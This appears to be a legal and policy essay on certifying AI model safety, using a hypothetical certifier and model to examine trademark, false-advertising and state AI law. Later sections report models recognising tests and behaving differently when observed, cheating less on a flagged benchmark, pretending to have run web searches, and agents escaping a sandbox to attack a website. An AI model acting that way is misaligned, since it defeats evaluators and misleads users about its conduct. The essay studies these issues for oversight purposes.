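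Since the statute covers services, it doesn't require anything to cross a border. The seller must know that the mark is counterfeit, but doesn't have to know that it is registered. This knowledge requirement would probably protect a developer that honestly believed its new version was covered, and the exception for authorised producers might protect a developer that didn't believe this.

Prosecutors have mostly brought counterfeit-mark cases over physical goods. Picayune Item's *Safety testing company battling counterfeiters from abroad* reports that a judge in Miami sentenced two people to more than seven years for conspiring to sell several lorry-loads of goods with fake marks, including UL's. Weller's *Counterfeit Certification Marks* mentions a Missouri company that pleaded guilty after importing thousands of lamps with false safety labels. Prosecutors would have to weigh a case about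 a fake seal on a web page against cases about goods that could cause fires.

### Where customs can't help

Heavner and Segers call customs seizure the most cost-effective remedy. The certifier records its registration with Customs and helps officers tell real marks from false ones, and the government handles the seizures. Antec argued that the seizure law protected only trademarks, but Judge Legge held that it covers certification marks too. By the time of the ruling, Customs had made more than 600 seizures of goods with counterfeit UL marks in about four years.

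The law applies to merchandise made abroad and imported into the United States. When an American opens a chatbot that runs on a server in another country, or somebody downloads a model, there is no merchandise for an officer to hold.

Customs could stop a laptop, a robot or a boxed server that arrived with a false Loadline mark on its packaging. Loadline would not need a registration for laptops, because the Ninth Circuit held in *USA v. Able Time, Inc* (2008) that Customs can fine an importer even if the mark's owner hasn't registered it for that kind of goods. The first fine can be as high as the suggested retail price of the genuine goods.

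Loadline would have to sue a foreign developer that sells only online. Weller points out that owners can enforce certification marks only in countries where they have registered them, and an American court order may have little effect on a company with no office or money in the United States. Loadline's best chance might be to ask American cloud companies and app stores to remove the false mark from their pages.

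### Finding false marks

Remedies help only if the certifier finds the misuse. In the ICCS case, the government could use screenshots of UL's online directory to show that PREMIUM was not listed on the day of import but was listed three weeks later. Loadline should save a dated copy of its register whenever an entry changes, because a court may need to know what it contained on a given date.

The body that licenses HDMI, the connector on most televisions, actively looks for false claims. Makers of its fastest cables must pass tests at an authorised centre before they can get a scannable label, and each label is specific to one brand and model number. CEPRO's *Cracking Down* (2025) reports that a cable sold as meeting the current specification without a label or a listing can trigger an investigation. The licensing body's staff also buy cables at random from shops and online marketplaces.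 A maker whose cable fails has to submit a plan for improvement, and it loses the right to use the brand after repeated failures.

Many of HDMI's leads come from licensed manufacturers who report their neighbours and from anonymous tips, which anyone can send through its website. In China, its investigators pose as buyers before the local authorities raid a factory, but some factories have been warned through group chats and emptied before the raid. Loadline could also get tips, though it has no factories to raid. Rival developers would watch each other's release pages closely, and a developer's own engineers would know if the version on sale wasn't the one that passed.

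In 2015 Benson Leung, an engineer at Google, bought and tested large numbers of USB-C cables and published which ones broke the specification. The next year USB-IF announced an authentication system in which a computer and the device plugged into it exchange digital certificates. The two machines do the checking, so the buyer doesn't have to look for a logo and judge whether it is real. USB-IF's president, Jeff Ravenscraft, said in Digital Trends' *USB's latest change is the long-overdue solution to preventable disaster* that consumers shouldn't have to test their own cables.

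### A credential for one model version

Loadline could issue something similar with each mark: a small file that a customer's software can check. For Tern 3 it would contain:

- the developer's name and the exact version name;
- digital fingerprints of the weights, the system prompt and the safeguard settings;
- the edition of the standard, the date of the last test and the expiry date;
- the web addresses where the developer and any listed resellers may offer the version; and
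- a public key for each of those sellers, which lets anybody verify that a message came from that seller's server.

Loadline would sign the file with its secret key. Anyone could check the signature against a key that Loadline publishes, and changing a single character in the file would make the check fail. Before using Tern 3, a bank's purchasing software would check the signature and the expiry date, and check the register to see whether Loadline had suspended the mark. It would then send the seller's server a random number to sign. A dishonest company could copy Tern 3's credential onto its own page, but its server couldn't sign the number because it wouldn't have the seller's secret key.

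For a downloaded model, the software would also compare the fingerprint of the weights with the one in the file. This check is stronger because the customer has the model itself.

The online check proves that the bank has reached the developer's server, but not which model is answering. A developer could present the credential for Tern 3 and serve a cheaper model behind it. Some server chips can sign a statement of the software they have loaded, which would narrow this gap if developers agreed to use them. Until then, Loadline would still need its daily test prompts and surprise inspections.

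The credential also doesn't protect people who don't check it. A picture of the three bars on a web page will fool most visitors, even without a valid credential attached. Loadline would gain more by persuading a few large cloud marketplaces to run the check automatically, and to hide the mark on any model that fails, than by asking millions of customers to check for themselves.

Someone who stole Loadline's signing key could issue false credentials detectable only by their absence from the register. Software also cannot detect a caption that overstates what a valid credential certifies, so a person has to read the page. If a developer writes "safety evaluated" without displaying a mark, the software has nothing to check.

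## Acting against safety claims that carry no mark

If Tern 3's developer writes "safety evaluated" on its release page in plain text, without the three bars, Loadline can't stop it under trademark law, because nobody owns those words. The claim may still be illegal if it deceives people. Three kinds of American law could apply, and each gives different people the right to sue:

- Section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, on false advertising, is for companies whose sales or reputation the claim has hurt, which mostly means competitors.
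- Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and only the FTC can enforce it.
- State consumer protection laws let attorneys general sue, and in many states customers can sue too.

Suppose the developer is choosing between three sentences:

| | What the developer writes | The facts |
|---|---|---|
| The invented test | "An independent laboratory evaluated Tern 3 for safety." | No outside laboratory did. |
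| The slogan | "Tern 3 sets a new standard for safety." | The marketing department liked it. |
| The half-truth | "Two independent laboratories evaluated Tern 3 for safety." | Both did, and both broke through its safeguards within an hour. |

### What a competitor has to prove

A company that sues under section 43(a) generally has to prove that:

1. the defendant's advertising made a false or misleading statement of fact about its own or another company's product;
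2. the statement deceived a substantial part of its audience, or tends to;
3. the statement was material, meaning likely to influence what people buy;
4. the defendant put it into interstate commerce; and
5. it has harmed the company that is suing, or probably will.

The invented test is the easiest case because courts usually presume that a literally false advertisement deceived people. The competitor then doesn't have to prove what buyers thought.

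A general safety slogan is probably puffery, a boast too vague to prove or disprove. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery on its own, so Pizza Hut had no claim against Papa John's over it. The slogan took on a factual meaning when Papa John's ran it beside comparisons of sauce and dough, but Pizza Hut still lost because it hadn't shown that the comparisons affected customers' choices. A developer that prints its slogan above a chart of test scores similarly risks having the slogan treated as a factual claim.

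The half-truth is harder for a competitor to attack, because every word is accurate. The competitor would have to show, usually with a survey, that many buyers read "evaluated" as "passed". POM Wonderful, which sells pomegranate juice, sued Coca-Cola over a drink that had "Pomegranate Blueberry" on its label and contained 0.3% pomegranate juice. In 2014 the Supreme Court let the case go ahead, but two years later a jury found for Coca-Cola.

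Claims that refer to tests are easier to challenge than claims that don't. If a developer writes "Tern 3 is safe", a competitor must prove that it isn't. If it writes "tests show that Tern 3 is safe", the competitor can win by proving that the tests don't support the conclusion. "Safety evaluated" is somewhere in between, depending on whether a court thinks it implies a result.

Customers can't sue under section 43(a), because the Supreme Court limited it in 2014 to plaintiffs with a commercial interest in sales or reputation. Loadline has such an interest and could argue that false "evaluated" claims cost it licence fees, but a court might find the connection too indirect. A rival developer has a better argument, though it would still have to show that it lost sales because of one sentence about safety.

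The developer might also reply that its system card is a scientific report, not an advertisement. In 2013 a federal appeals court dismissed a drug maker's complaint about a rival's journal article, holding that conclusions drawn from honestly described data, on a question scientists still dispute, aren't false advertising. This would protect a developer that interprets its evaluation results optimistically, but not one that claims its model was tested by a laboratory that doesn't exist.

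### The FTC's test

The FTC considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and the misleading part is material. The agency doesn't have to show that anybody believed the claim or that the company meant to deceive. It judges a claim aimed at a particular group by how that group would understand it. Computer security specialists reading a system card may know that "evaluated" doesn't mean "passed", but most visitors to a release page won't.

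The FTC also expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. The agency can therefore win by showing that the developer lacked good evidence, even if the claim might turn out to be true, which gives it an advantage over a competitor that sues.

The FTC can also act against half-truths without a survey. In 1942 *Reader's Digest* had a laboratory compare cigarettes and concluded that the differences between brands were too small to matter. Old Gold had marginally the least nicotine and tar, and its maker advertised the result. The FTC ordered the company to stop, and a federal appeals court upheld the order in 1950, although the advertisements reported the figures correctly. Tern 3's half-truth is worse, because Old Gold did do well in the test.

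The penalty is weak because the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It obtains an order, as it did against TRUSTe, and can seek fines if the company breaks it.

### State consumer law

State tests for deception are often close to the FTC's. Florida's complaint against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, filed on June 1, 2026, quotes the state's definition of a deceptive act as one "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances", to the consumer's detriment. Florida alleges, among other things, that OpenAI falsely claimed that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing. The state can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive.

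Florida will have to persuade a court to accept its definition of "adequate". The claim "safety evaluated" on its own is easier to defend, because it can be true even if the evaluation was poor.

New York customers can sue over deceptive practices for their actual losses or a minimum of $50, and possibly triple damages if the violation was wilful, according to BillTrack50's summary of a 2026 bill. Hinshaw's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment to the New York FAIR Business Practices* explains that only the state's attorney general can sue over practices that are unfair or abusive rather than deceptive. Because $50 is little reason to hire a lawyer, customers who are deceived will usually depend on the attorney general as well.

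### The Green Guides on seals

The FTC's most developed guidance on seals is in its Green Guides, which advise companies on environmental marketing. The Guides are not binding, so the FTC must still prove deception under section 5. They apply to AI only by analogy, but the analogy is useful because they are mostly about what people infer from a seal, and people probably make similar inferences about software.

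Under 16 CFR 260.6 (eCFR, *Certifications and seals of approval*), a company may not misrepresent that an independent third party has certified its product. In one of the section's invented examples, a paint maker awards its own product a "GreenLogo" seal. The seal is deceptive unless clear and prominent words beside it say that the maker awarded it and limit the claim to specific benefits. A developer that designed a "SafeModel" badge for its own releases would need similar words.

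Independence is a matter of who controls the standard, not just who owns the seal:

| Example in the Guides | Who controls the seal | Deceptive? |
|---|---|---|
| "American Institute of Degradable Materials" | A trade association, but a consensus body wrote the standard and an independent auditor applies it | Probably not |
| "The Forest Products Industry Association" | An industry certifier whose name makes that clear | Probably not |
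| "Certified Non-Toxic" | An expert certifier with a mostly non-industry board, but industry members can veto changes to the standard | Yes |

The "Certified Non-Toxic" example matters most for AI. The Lanham Act would probably let a consortium of developers own a mark. But if its members could veto stricter limits, a "Certified Safe" seal would be deceptive by the Guides' reasoning, even if professors sat on the board. The consortium could put its industry ties in its name, like the forest products association, or give up the veto. Loadline avoids this problem because developers have no vote on its standard.

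Under the Guides, paying for certification doesn't make a certifier less independent. Consumers expect companies to pay a reasonable fee, so an advertiser needn't disclose it. A developer that owned part of the laboratory would have to disclose its stake.

The Guides also require a seal to convey what it is based on. For example, a globe with the word "EarthSmart" suggests far-reaching environmental benefits, so it misleads if the certifier evaluated only chemical emissions. The company can fix this by writing next to the globe that the product meets EarthSmart's standards for reduced emissions during use. The short line naming Loadline's three hazards would serve the same purpose.

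A link to further details doesn't always keep a claim from misleading. In another example, a certifier checks 35 attributes of a window cleaner. The seal may refer readers to a website for the list, but only because the wording on the bottle no longer misleads on its own. So a developer whose release page says "evaluated by two laboratories" can't rely on a link to a system card to disclose the failures.

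The Guides treat membership in the same way. A lighting company that shows the emblem of the "EcoFriendly Building Association" must make clear that the association hasn't evaluated its lamps. A company with a genuine third-party certificate must still have evidence for everything the seal reasonably conveys.

### Seals with little or nothing behind them

Tested Green sold environmental certifications between 2009 and 2010. It called itself the nation's leading certification programme, with over 45,000 certifications. According to the FTC, it had more than 100 customers and never tested any of them. It charged $189.95 for a "Rapid" certification and $549.95 for a "Pro" one, and customers got a logo and a link to a page that "verified" their status. Two associations appeared to endorse it, but the owner of Tested Green ran both. He settled in 2011 under an order that barred further misrepresentations.

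AI buyers should remember that the verification page worked like a public register, even though nobody had checked anything before adding a name to it.

The FTC has also pursued seals that had some checking behind them, or that companies had awarded to themselves:

- ControlScan sold privacy and security seals to websites and settled in 2010. The FTC said it did little or nothing to verify some of the sites, and put a current date on seals although it didn't review the sites every day.
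- Ecobaby Organics, a mattress company, advertised a seal from the National Association of Organic Mattress Industry. The FTC said in 2013 that the association was Ecobaby under another name.
- Benjamin Moore, the paint maker, used a "Green Promise" seal without making clear that it was the company's own. It settled in 2017. The case is almost exactly the GreenLogo example.

The FTC has used section 5 against companies that sold sham seals to others, such as Tested Green and ControlScan, and against companies that displayed their own, such as Ecobaby and Benjamin Moore. Under existing law, it could do the same to anyone who sold "AI Safety Evaluated" badges without testing.

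### The FTC's cases on AI claims

The FTC has already applied section 5 of the FTC Act to claims about how well AI products work. DoNotPay advertised a "robot lawyer" but, according to the FTC, never tested whether its output matched a human lawyer's. The company agreed in 2024 to pay $193,000. IntelliVision said its facial recognition software was free of racial and gender bias and had been trained on millions of faces. In December 2024, the FTC said that the software had been trained on the faces of closer to 100,000 people and that the company lacked evidence for its claim about bias.

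In January 2025 accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million over its claim that its AI tool could make any website comply with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines. Because the guidelines are a published standard, the case closely resembles a false claim of conformance. Three months later the FTC acted against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. In an independent test on general writing, the detector was right 53% of the time, little better than chance.

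The Workado case shows that the FTC remained interested in exaggerated AI claims after the change of administration. The agency has become more cautious in other respects. In December 2025 it cancelled an order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, partly because it thought the order burdened innovation. But that case was about what customers might do with the tool, not about a false claim by its maker.

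None of these companies developed the most capable models, and in each case an ordinary test, such as counting how often a detector is right, could settle most of the argument. A court would need much longer to decide whether a developer had adequately tested its model's ability to help someone with biological weapons.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Two states have passed laws that deal directly with what these developers say about safety. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, describes the law as trusting developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify developers' claims.

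Subdivision (e) of Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* bars a frontier developer from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its own published safety framework. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

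A frontier developer is one that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large frontier developer also has more than $500 million in annual revenue. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. For instance, the term covers expert-level help with biological weapons but not invented legal citations or a biased hiring tool.

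The ban covers more developers than the penalty does. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law), only a large frontier developer faces the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The legislature weakened both the ban and the penalty before passing the bill. A California Assembly analysis lists the good-faith exemption and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million among the changes.

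The claim about Tern 3's invented test would violate subdivision (e) if buyers would take the test to cover catastrophic risks, and the developer could hardly claim good faith. The half-truth probably would too, because subdivision (e) bans misleading statements as well as false ones. The slogan probably wouldn't violate it.

SB 53 also makes such claims easier to check. When a large developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. It can include this summary in a system card. If the developer claims on its release page that independent laboratories tested the model, anyone can compare that claim with the third-party involvement described in the card.

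New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar but not yet in force. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act's penalties cover false statements and can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Only the state can sue. The act's definition of catastrophic risk matches California's and, according to Davis Polk, excludes cases where a model repeats information that is already public.

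Illinois has gone further by requiring large AI companies to undergo independent audits every year, under a law signed on July 6 (ABC7 Chicago, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*, 2026). Those companies will be able to truthfully describe themselves as "independently audited," which buyers could misread as easily as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

The federal government may try to stop some of this. A December 2025 executive order tells federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Ordinary consumer protection laws are probably safer from these challenges, because they apply to every business and don't mention AI.

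### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by repeatedly saying it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. It also alleges that OpenAI didn't follow its own internal policies, and says the company has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The court hasn't yet decided whether OpenAI misled anyone.

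Those allegations sound like a case under subdivision (e), but the complaint's caption cites the state's unfair competition law and its public nuisance law, not SB 53. The older laws may simply be more useful. The unfair competition law has no good-faith exemption, and a nuisance claim lets the state ask the court to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models. (The unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other laws, so SB 53 could still come into the case.)

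SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, called the gap a mistake. California doesn't seem to have brought any case based mainly on the false-statement ban, so nobody knows yet how generously courts will read "good faith".

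Other states are using general consumer law too. Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) says the state is examining whether OpenAI's failure to keep its products safe broke Alabama's consumer protection laws.

### What developers may still write

A developer that wants to avoid all these laws, and has no mark, can still say quite a lot:

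| Unmarked claim | Lawful? |
|---|---|
| "Our staff tested Tern 3 for help with biological weapons, and it stayed under our limit" | Yes, if it is true |
| "Safety evaluated" | Yes, if real tests took place and the developer isn't hiding bad results |
| "Independently safety evaluated" | Only if somebody the developer doesn't control did the evaluating |
| "Met Loadline's limits in our own tests" | Yes under advertising law, if it is true and "our own tests" is easy to see, though the use of Loadline's name could still cause a trademark dispute |
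| "Tern 3 sets a new standard for safety" | Usually, unless the rest of the page gives it a factual meaning |
| "Certified safe" | Almost never, since it suggests an outside certifier and a result that no test could support |

A developer could still test its model on an easy set of questions, see it pass, and truthfully write "safety evaluated". The FTC might argue that the words imply a serious test. For claims about health and safety, it normally expects evidence from methods that experts generally accept as reliable. AI safety evaluation has few such methods, so a developer with weak tests could find an expert to defend them. A published certification standard would help even against developers that never applied for the mark, because the FTC or a state could ask why their tests fell so far short of it.

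## Judging what a genuine mark proves about safety

Suppose Tern 3 has passed Loadline's tests and its developer displays the mark as the licence allows. A rival developer then runs similar tests, gets past the safeguards every time, and sues, arguing that the mark is false advertising. Two American cases about building products suggest that the rival would lose.

### Forty-eight failed switches

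Board-Tech and Eaton both make decorative light switches that carry the UL mark. The switches would be hard to sell without it, because electrical codes across the country require switches in new buildings to comply with the UL 20 standard. Board-Tech's engineers tested 48 of Eaton's switches and reported that all of them failed. Board-Tech sued Eaton for false advertising without sending its results to UL.

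Forrest, the trial judge, dismissed the case in October 2017, at a stage when she had to assume that the test results were right. One reason was that Board-Tech had attacked three whole product lines without identifying the models it tested. The other reason, which matters more to certifiers, was that Eaton's use of the mark wasn't deceptive. Under UL's registrations, the mark certifies only that representative samples conform, and Board-Tech admitted that Eaton had UL's permission to use it. Forrest thought Board-Tech was trying to police UL's mark. If UL was neglecting that job, Board-Tech could petition to cancel the registration. She also feared that competitors would use such lawsuits to gain access to each other's designs.

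A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of Board-Tech's suit against Eaton in June 2018. *Board-Tech Electronic Co., Ltd. v. Eaton Corporation* (2018) held that "UL 20" on a switch means only that UL has certified the product and continues to do so. To prove the words literally false, Board-Tech needed facts showing that UL itself considered the switches non-compliant. Board-Tech objected that an outsider can't know what a manufacturer has changed without seeing its documents. The judges replied that nothing prevented Board-Tech from asking UL to re-test the switches.

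In the 1980s, Teledyne altered some electrical connectors after UL had approved them and kept using the UL mark. Its competitor Burndy told UL, which tested the altered connectors and found them non-compliant. Burndy then sued Teledyne, and the court let the case go ahead.

The appeals court decided Board-Tech's case by summary order, which doesn't bind later courts. A trial judge in New York followed it anyway in March 2026, in a case where the challenger had better evidence.

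### Fire shutters

McKeon and U.S. Smoke & Fire sell shutters that close off openings in a building to hold back flames and gas. Building codes require a certificate that the shutters meet another UL standard, 10B. Guardian, a certifier, witnessed tests of U.S. Smoke & Fire's shutters and certified them, and U.S. Smoke & Fire said so on its website. McKeon obtained the confidential test reports and argued that the results didn't justify the certificates.

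So McKeon, unlike Board-Tech, was using the evidence behind the certifier's decision to attack that decision. It relied on the rule that a company advertising what "tests show" can lose a false advertising suit if the tests don't support the claim. The judge held that U.S. Smoke & Fire had instead claimed that a third party had certified its products, which was "literally true" (Capriel, 2026, *Fire Shutter Maker Beats Rival's False Ad Suit Over Certification*).

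The judge also thought the rule about tests applied only to companies claiming to be better than their competitors. The law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2026), in *challenge to whether certification agency did its job*, thinks this is wrong, even if the result was right. If an advertisement claims that tests prove a pill treats headaches, a competitor should be able to show that they don't, whether or not the advertisement mentions other pills. But McKeon had no re-test by a certifier and no evidence that the certificates were missing.

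It is a little odd that an AI developer that writes "tests show that Tern 3 resists jailbreaks" has to be able to defend the tests, while one that displays the Loadline mark may need to show only that Loadline granted it. Requiring only that protects honest developers from rivals with badly run tests, and nobody outside Board-Tech had checked the 48 failures it reported. It also protects a developer whose certifier was careless.

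### What an outsider can still do

Somebody who finds a certified model unsafe has several options left:

- **Ask Loadline to re-test the model.** If Loadline withdraws the mark and the developer keeps displaying it, the claim becomes false and a competitor can sue.
- **Show that the model has changed since the tests.** The appeals court said this would "perhaps" be enough even if the certifier hadn't acted.
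- **Prove that buyers misread the mark.** Board-Tech tried this argument too, but offered no evidence of what consumers believed. A competitor with a good survey might do better.
- **Petition to cancel the registration.** The petitioner has to show that the mark harms it and that Loadline has lost control, and a single bad result probably wouldn't prove that after UL's win against Midwest.
- **Complain to the FTC or a state attorney general.** They don't have to be competitors to act, and a genuine certificate doesn't excuse the developer from having evidence of its own.

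An academic or a hobbyist can't sue for false advertising under the Lanham Act, so asking for a re-test will usually be the best choice. Whether that works depends on the certifier's willingness to find out that it was wrong, and a certifier with fewer than ten clients might be slow to re-test. Loadline should therefore promise to answer each report within a fixed time and publish what it decided, including when it decided to do nothing.

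### Four gaps between conformance and safety

A bad result from an outside test doesn't always mean the certifier made a mistake. A product can meet every written requirement and still be dangerous, for at least four reasons.

| Gap | Appliance or electrical product | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| The sample differs from the product | Teledyne altered its connectors after UL had approved them | GPT-5.4 misbehaved more often in ChatGPT than in OpenAI's simulation of it |
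| The standard omits a hazard | A fire extinguisher with UL's approval could stop working | GPT-5.1 pretended to search the web, a fault that OpenAI wasn't yet tracking |
| The product behaves differently under test | Refrigerators saved energy in laboratory conditions | Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less when its prompt mentioned a benchmark |
| Use differs from the test | Laboratories tested vacuum cleaners empty | Safeguards can weaken in long conversations |

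The AI examples in the first two rows come from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a 2026 OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues. They took real ChatGPT conversations, deleted everything after one of the user's messages, and had a new model write the next reply. They used the number of bad replies to forecast how often the model would misbehave after release, then compared the forecasts with its actual behavior.

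Most forecasts were fairly close. The worst was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2. Although the researchers tested the right model, small differences between the simulation's set-up and the real ChatGPT caused most of the error. A certifier's laboratory could easily make the same mistake, which is a good reason to repeat some tests from an ordinary customer account.

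Calculator hacking is another example of a missing hazard. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and nobody at OpenAI was counting it then. The researchers later found that an automated search through simulated replies would have caught it before release, though they admit that this is only one success and that the fault was fairly common. A standard that lists three hazards would miss it even if the laboratory did everything properly.

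Amerex built the extinguisher in *Caplaco One Inc v. Amerex Corp* (1977) as intended, and UL approved it. But Amerex's president testified that the company knew about a resealing problem that could leave an extinguisher inoperable, and that about 20% of extinguishers on the market had it. Either UL's requirements didn't cover the problem or its tests missed it, and the result for the buyer was the same.

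A product can perform differently in ordinary use than in the test. Dyson challenged the European Union's energy label for vacuum cleaners because the test used an empty dust container, whereas people mostly vacuum with some dust in the container, and suction can fall as it fills. An EU court annulled the labelling rules in 2018. Similarly, OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable as a conversation grows. A laboratory that sends one prompt at a time would miss this. It isn't clear how much this matters for faults in general, since Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in early attempts to simulate several turns instead of one.

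Certifiers can narrow three of these gaps by checking the version on sale, covering more hazards in the standard and making the tests more like ordinary use. A product that behaves differently when it is being tested is much harder to deal with.

### Products that react to the test

In 2010 the Australian consumer group Choice reported that two LG refrigerator models switched to an energy-saving mode when they sensed conditions like those in a test laboratory. LG agreed to compensate buyers. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution during the test.

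Engineers built those controls, but nobody needs to build anything similar into an AI model, because a model that has learned a lot about the world can often work out that a prompt looks like a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. It also reports that models sometimes act differently when they believe they are being observed. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. That figure measures suspicion, which does not always change what a model does.

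Tests are easy to recognise. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real conversations, it labelled about 99% or more of the transcripts from each set of ordinary evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of the real conversations. Tests were often recognisable by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py.

There is some evidence that recognising a test changes a model's results, but it is uneven. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment with a task that tempts a model to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a couple of days' work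 on one very obvious trap, and the author calls it tentative. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), of Apollo Research and OpenAI, also report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

In Anthropic's own audits, reviewers used tools that read a model's internal state, and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the models' behaviour, or in which direction. The complaint seems fair, because a certifier would need to know both to correct a test score.

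A safety test can make a model look worse than it is, although most people would guess that a model behaves better when it notices a test, as Volkswagen's cars did. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model what the test was for changed the results significantly, and a false description moved them substantially in the opposite direction from a true one. Telling it only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. The gap was widest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. Loadline might therefore refuse a mark to a model that deserved it.

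One remedy is to use tests that look like real use. In OpenAI's simulation, the detector classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. But the method needs recent conversations from real users, which OpenAI notes outside evaluators generally can't get because they are private. The researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The typical forecast was then wrong by a factor of 2.4 instead of 1.8, and the method picked the better-behaved of two models about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

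Loadline could ask the developer to run the simulation on its own servers, while a laboratory chooses the sample and writes the instructions for grading the replies. This would help find faults like calculator hacking, but it would help much less with jailbreaks, since few ordinary conversations contain a serious attack.

A model that behaves differently in tests also causes a legal problem. Under the reasoning in Board-Tech, a mark is true as long as the certifier stands by it and the product hasn't changed. Volkswagen's cars hadn't changed since their approval, but the company had obtained that approval by deception. The appeals court might well treat a mark obtained that way as false if it had to decide, but its opinion doesn't settle the question. Loadline's licence should therefore provide that a developer never had permission to use the mark if it knew when it applied that the model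 behaved differently in tests and didn't disclose this.

### No failures in 3,000 prompts

Even if the sample is right, the hazards are complete and the model behaves normally, a clean result rules out less than most buyers would think. Suppose Loadline's laboratory sends Tern 3 3,000 independent jailbreak prompts and none of them works. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of getting 3,000 clean results in a row would be 0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times, which is about 5%. The laboratory can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. (A quick way to get the same answer is to divide three by the number of clean prompts.)

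If people have 10 million similar conversations with Tern 3 every day, a rate of 0.1% would produce about 10,000 failures a day. The real number might be zero, but 3,000 prompts are too few to tell the difference.

| Prompts with no failures | Failure rate still possible | Failures a day still possible in 10 million similar conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
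| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

A laboratory could easily automate 30,000 prompts. Thirty million would be expensive, and somebody would have to check that the prompts weren't all versions of the same few ideas. Williams and colleagues similarly note that their own method is unlikely to reveal a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations if it simulates only one million.

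The calculation depends heavily on the words "independent" and "similar". Suppose the 3,000 prompts are really 100 attacks, each reworded 30 times, and the versions of each attack tend to succeed or fail together. The laboratory then has closer to 100 independent results than 3,000, and the possible failure rate rises to about 3%, or 300,000 failures a day.

Assuming that real conversations are similar to the laboratory's prompts can overstate or understate the number of failures. Few customers try to jailbreak a model. If only one conversation in 10,000 resembles the laboratory's prompts, Tern 3 faces 1,000 attacks a day, and a failure rate of 0.1% means about one success a day. But real attackers don't pick their prompts at random. Once someone publishes a jailbreak that works, others can copy it, and it may work nearly every time.

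So a limit of "no more than 0.1%" might be strict for rude replies but reckless for pathogen recipes, because ten thousand rude replies a day would be embarrassing, while one usable recipe could be a disaster. For each hazard, Loadline's register should show the number of independent prompts, the number that got through and the highest failure rate consistent with the result. Most buyers won't read those figures, but a bank's security staff would.

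### When a certifier answers for harm

If a certified product injures someone, the victim may want to sue the certifier as well as the maker, particularly if the maker has no money. American courts have sometimes allowed such suits.

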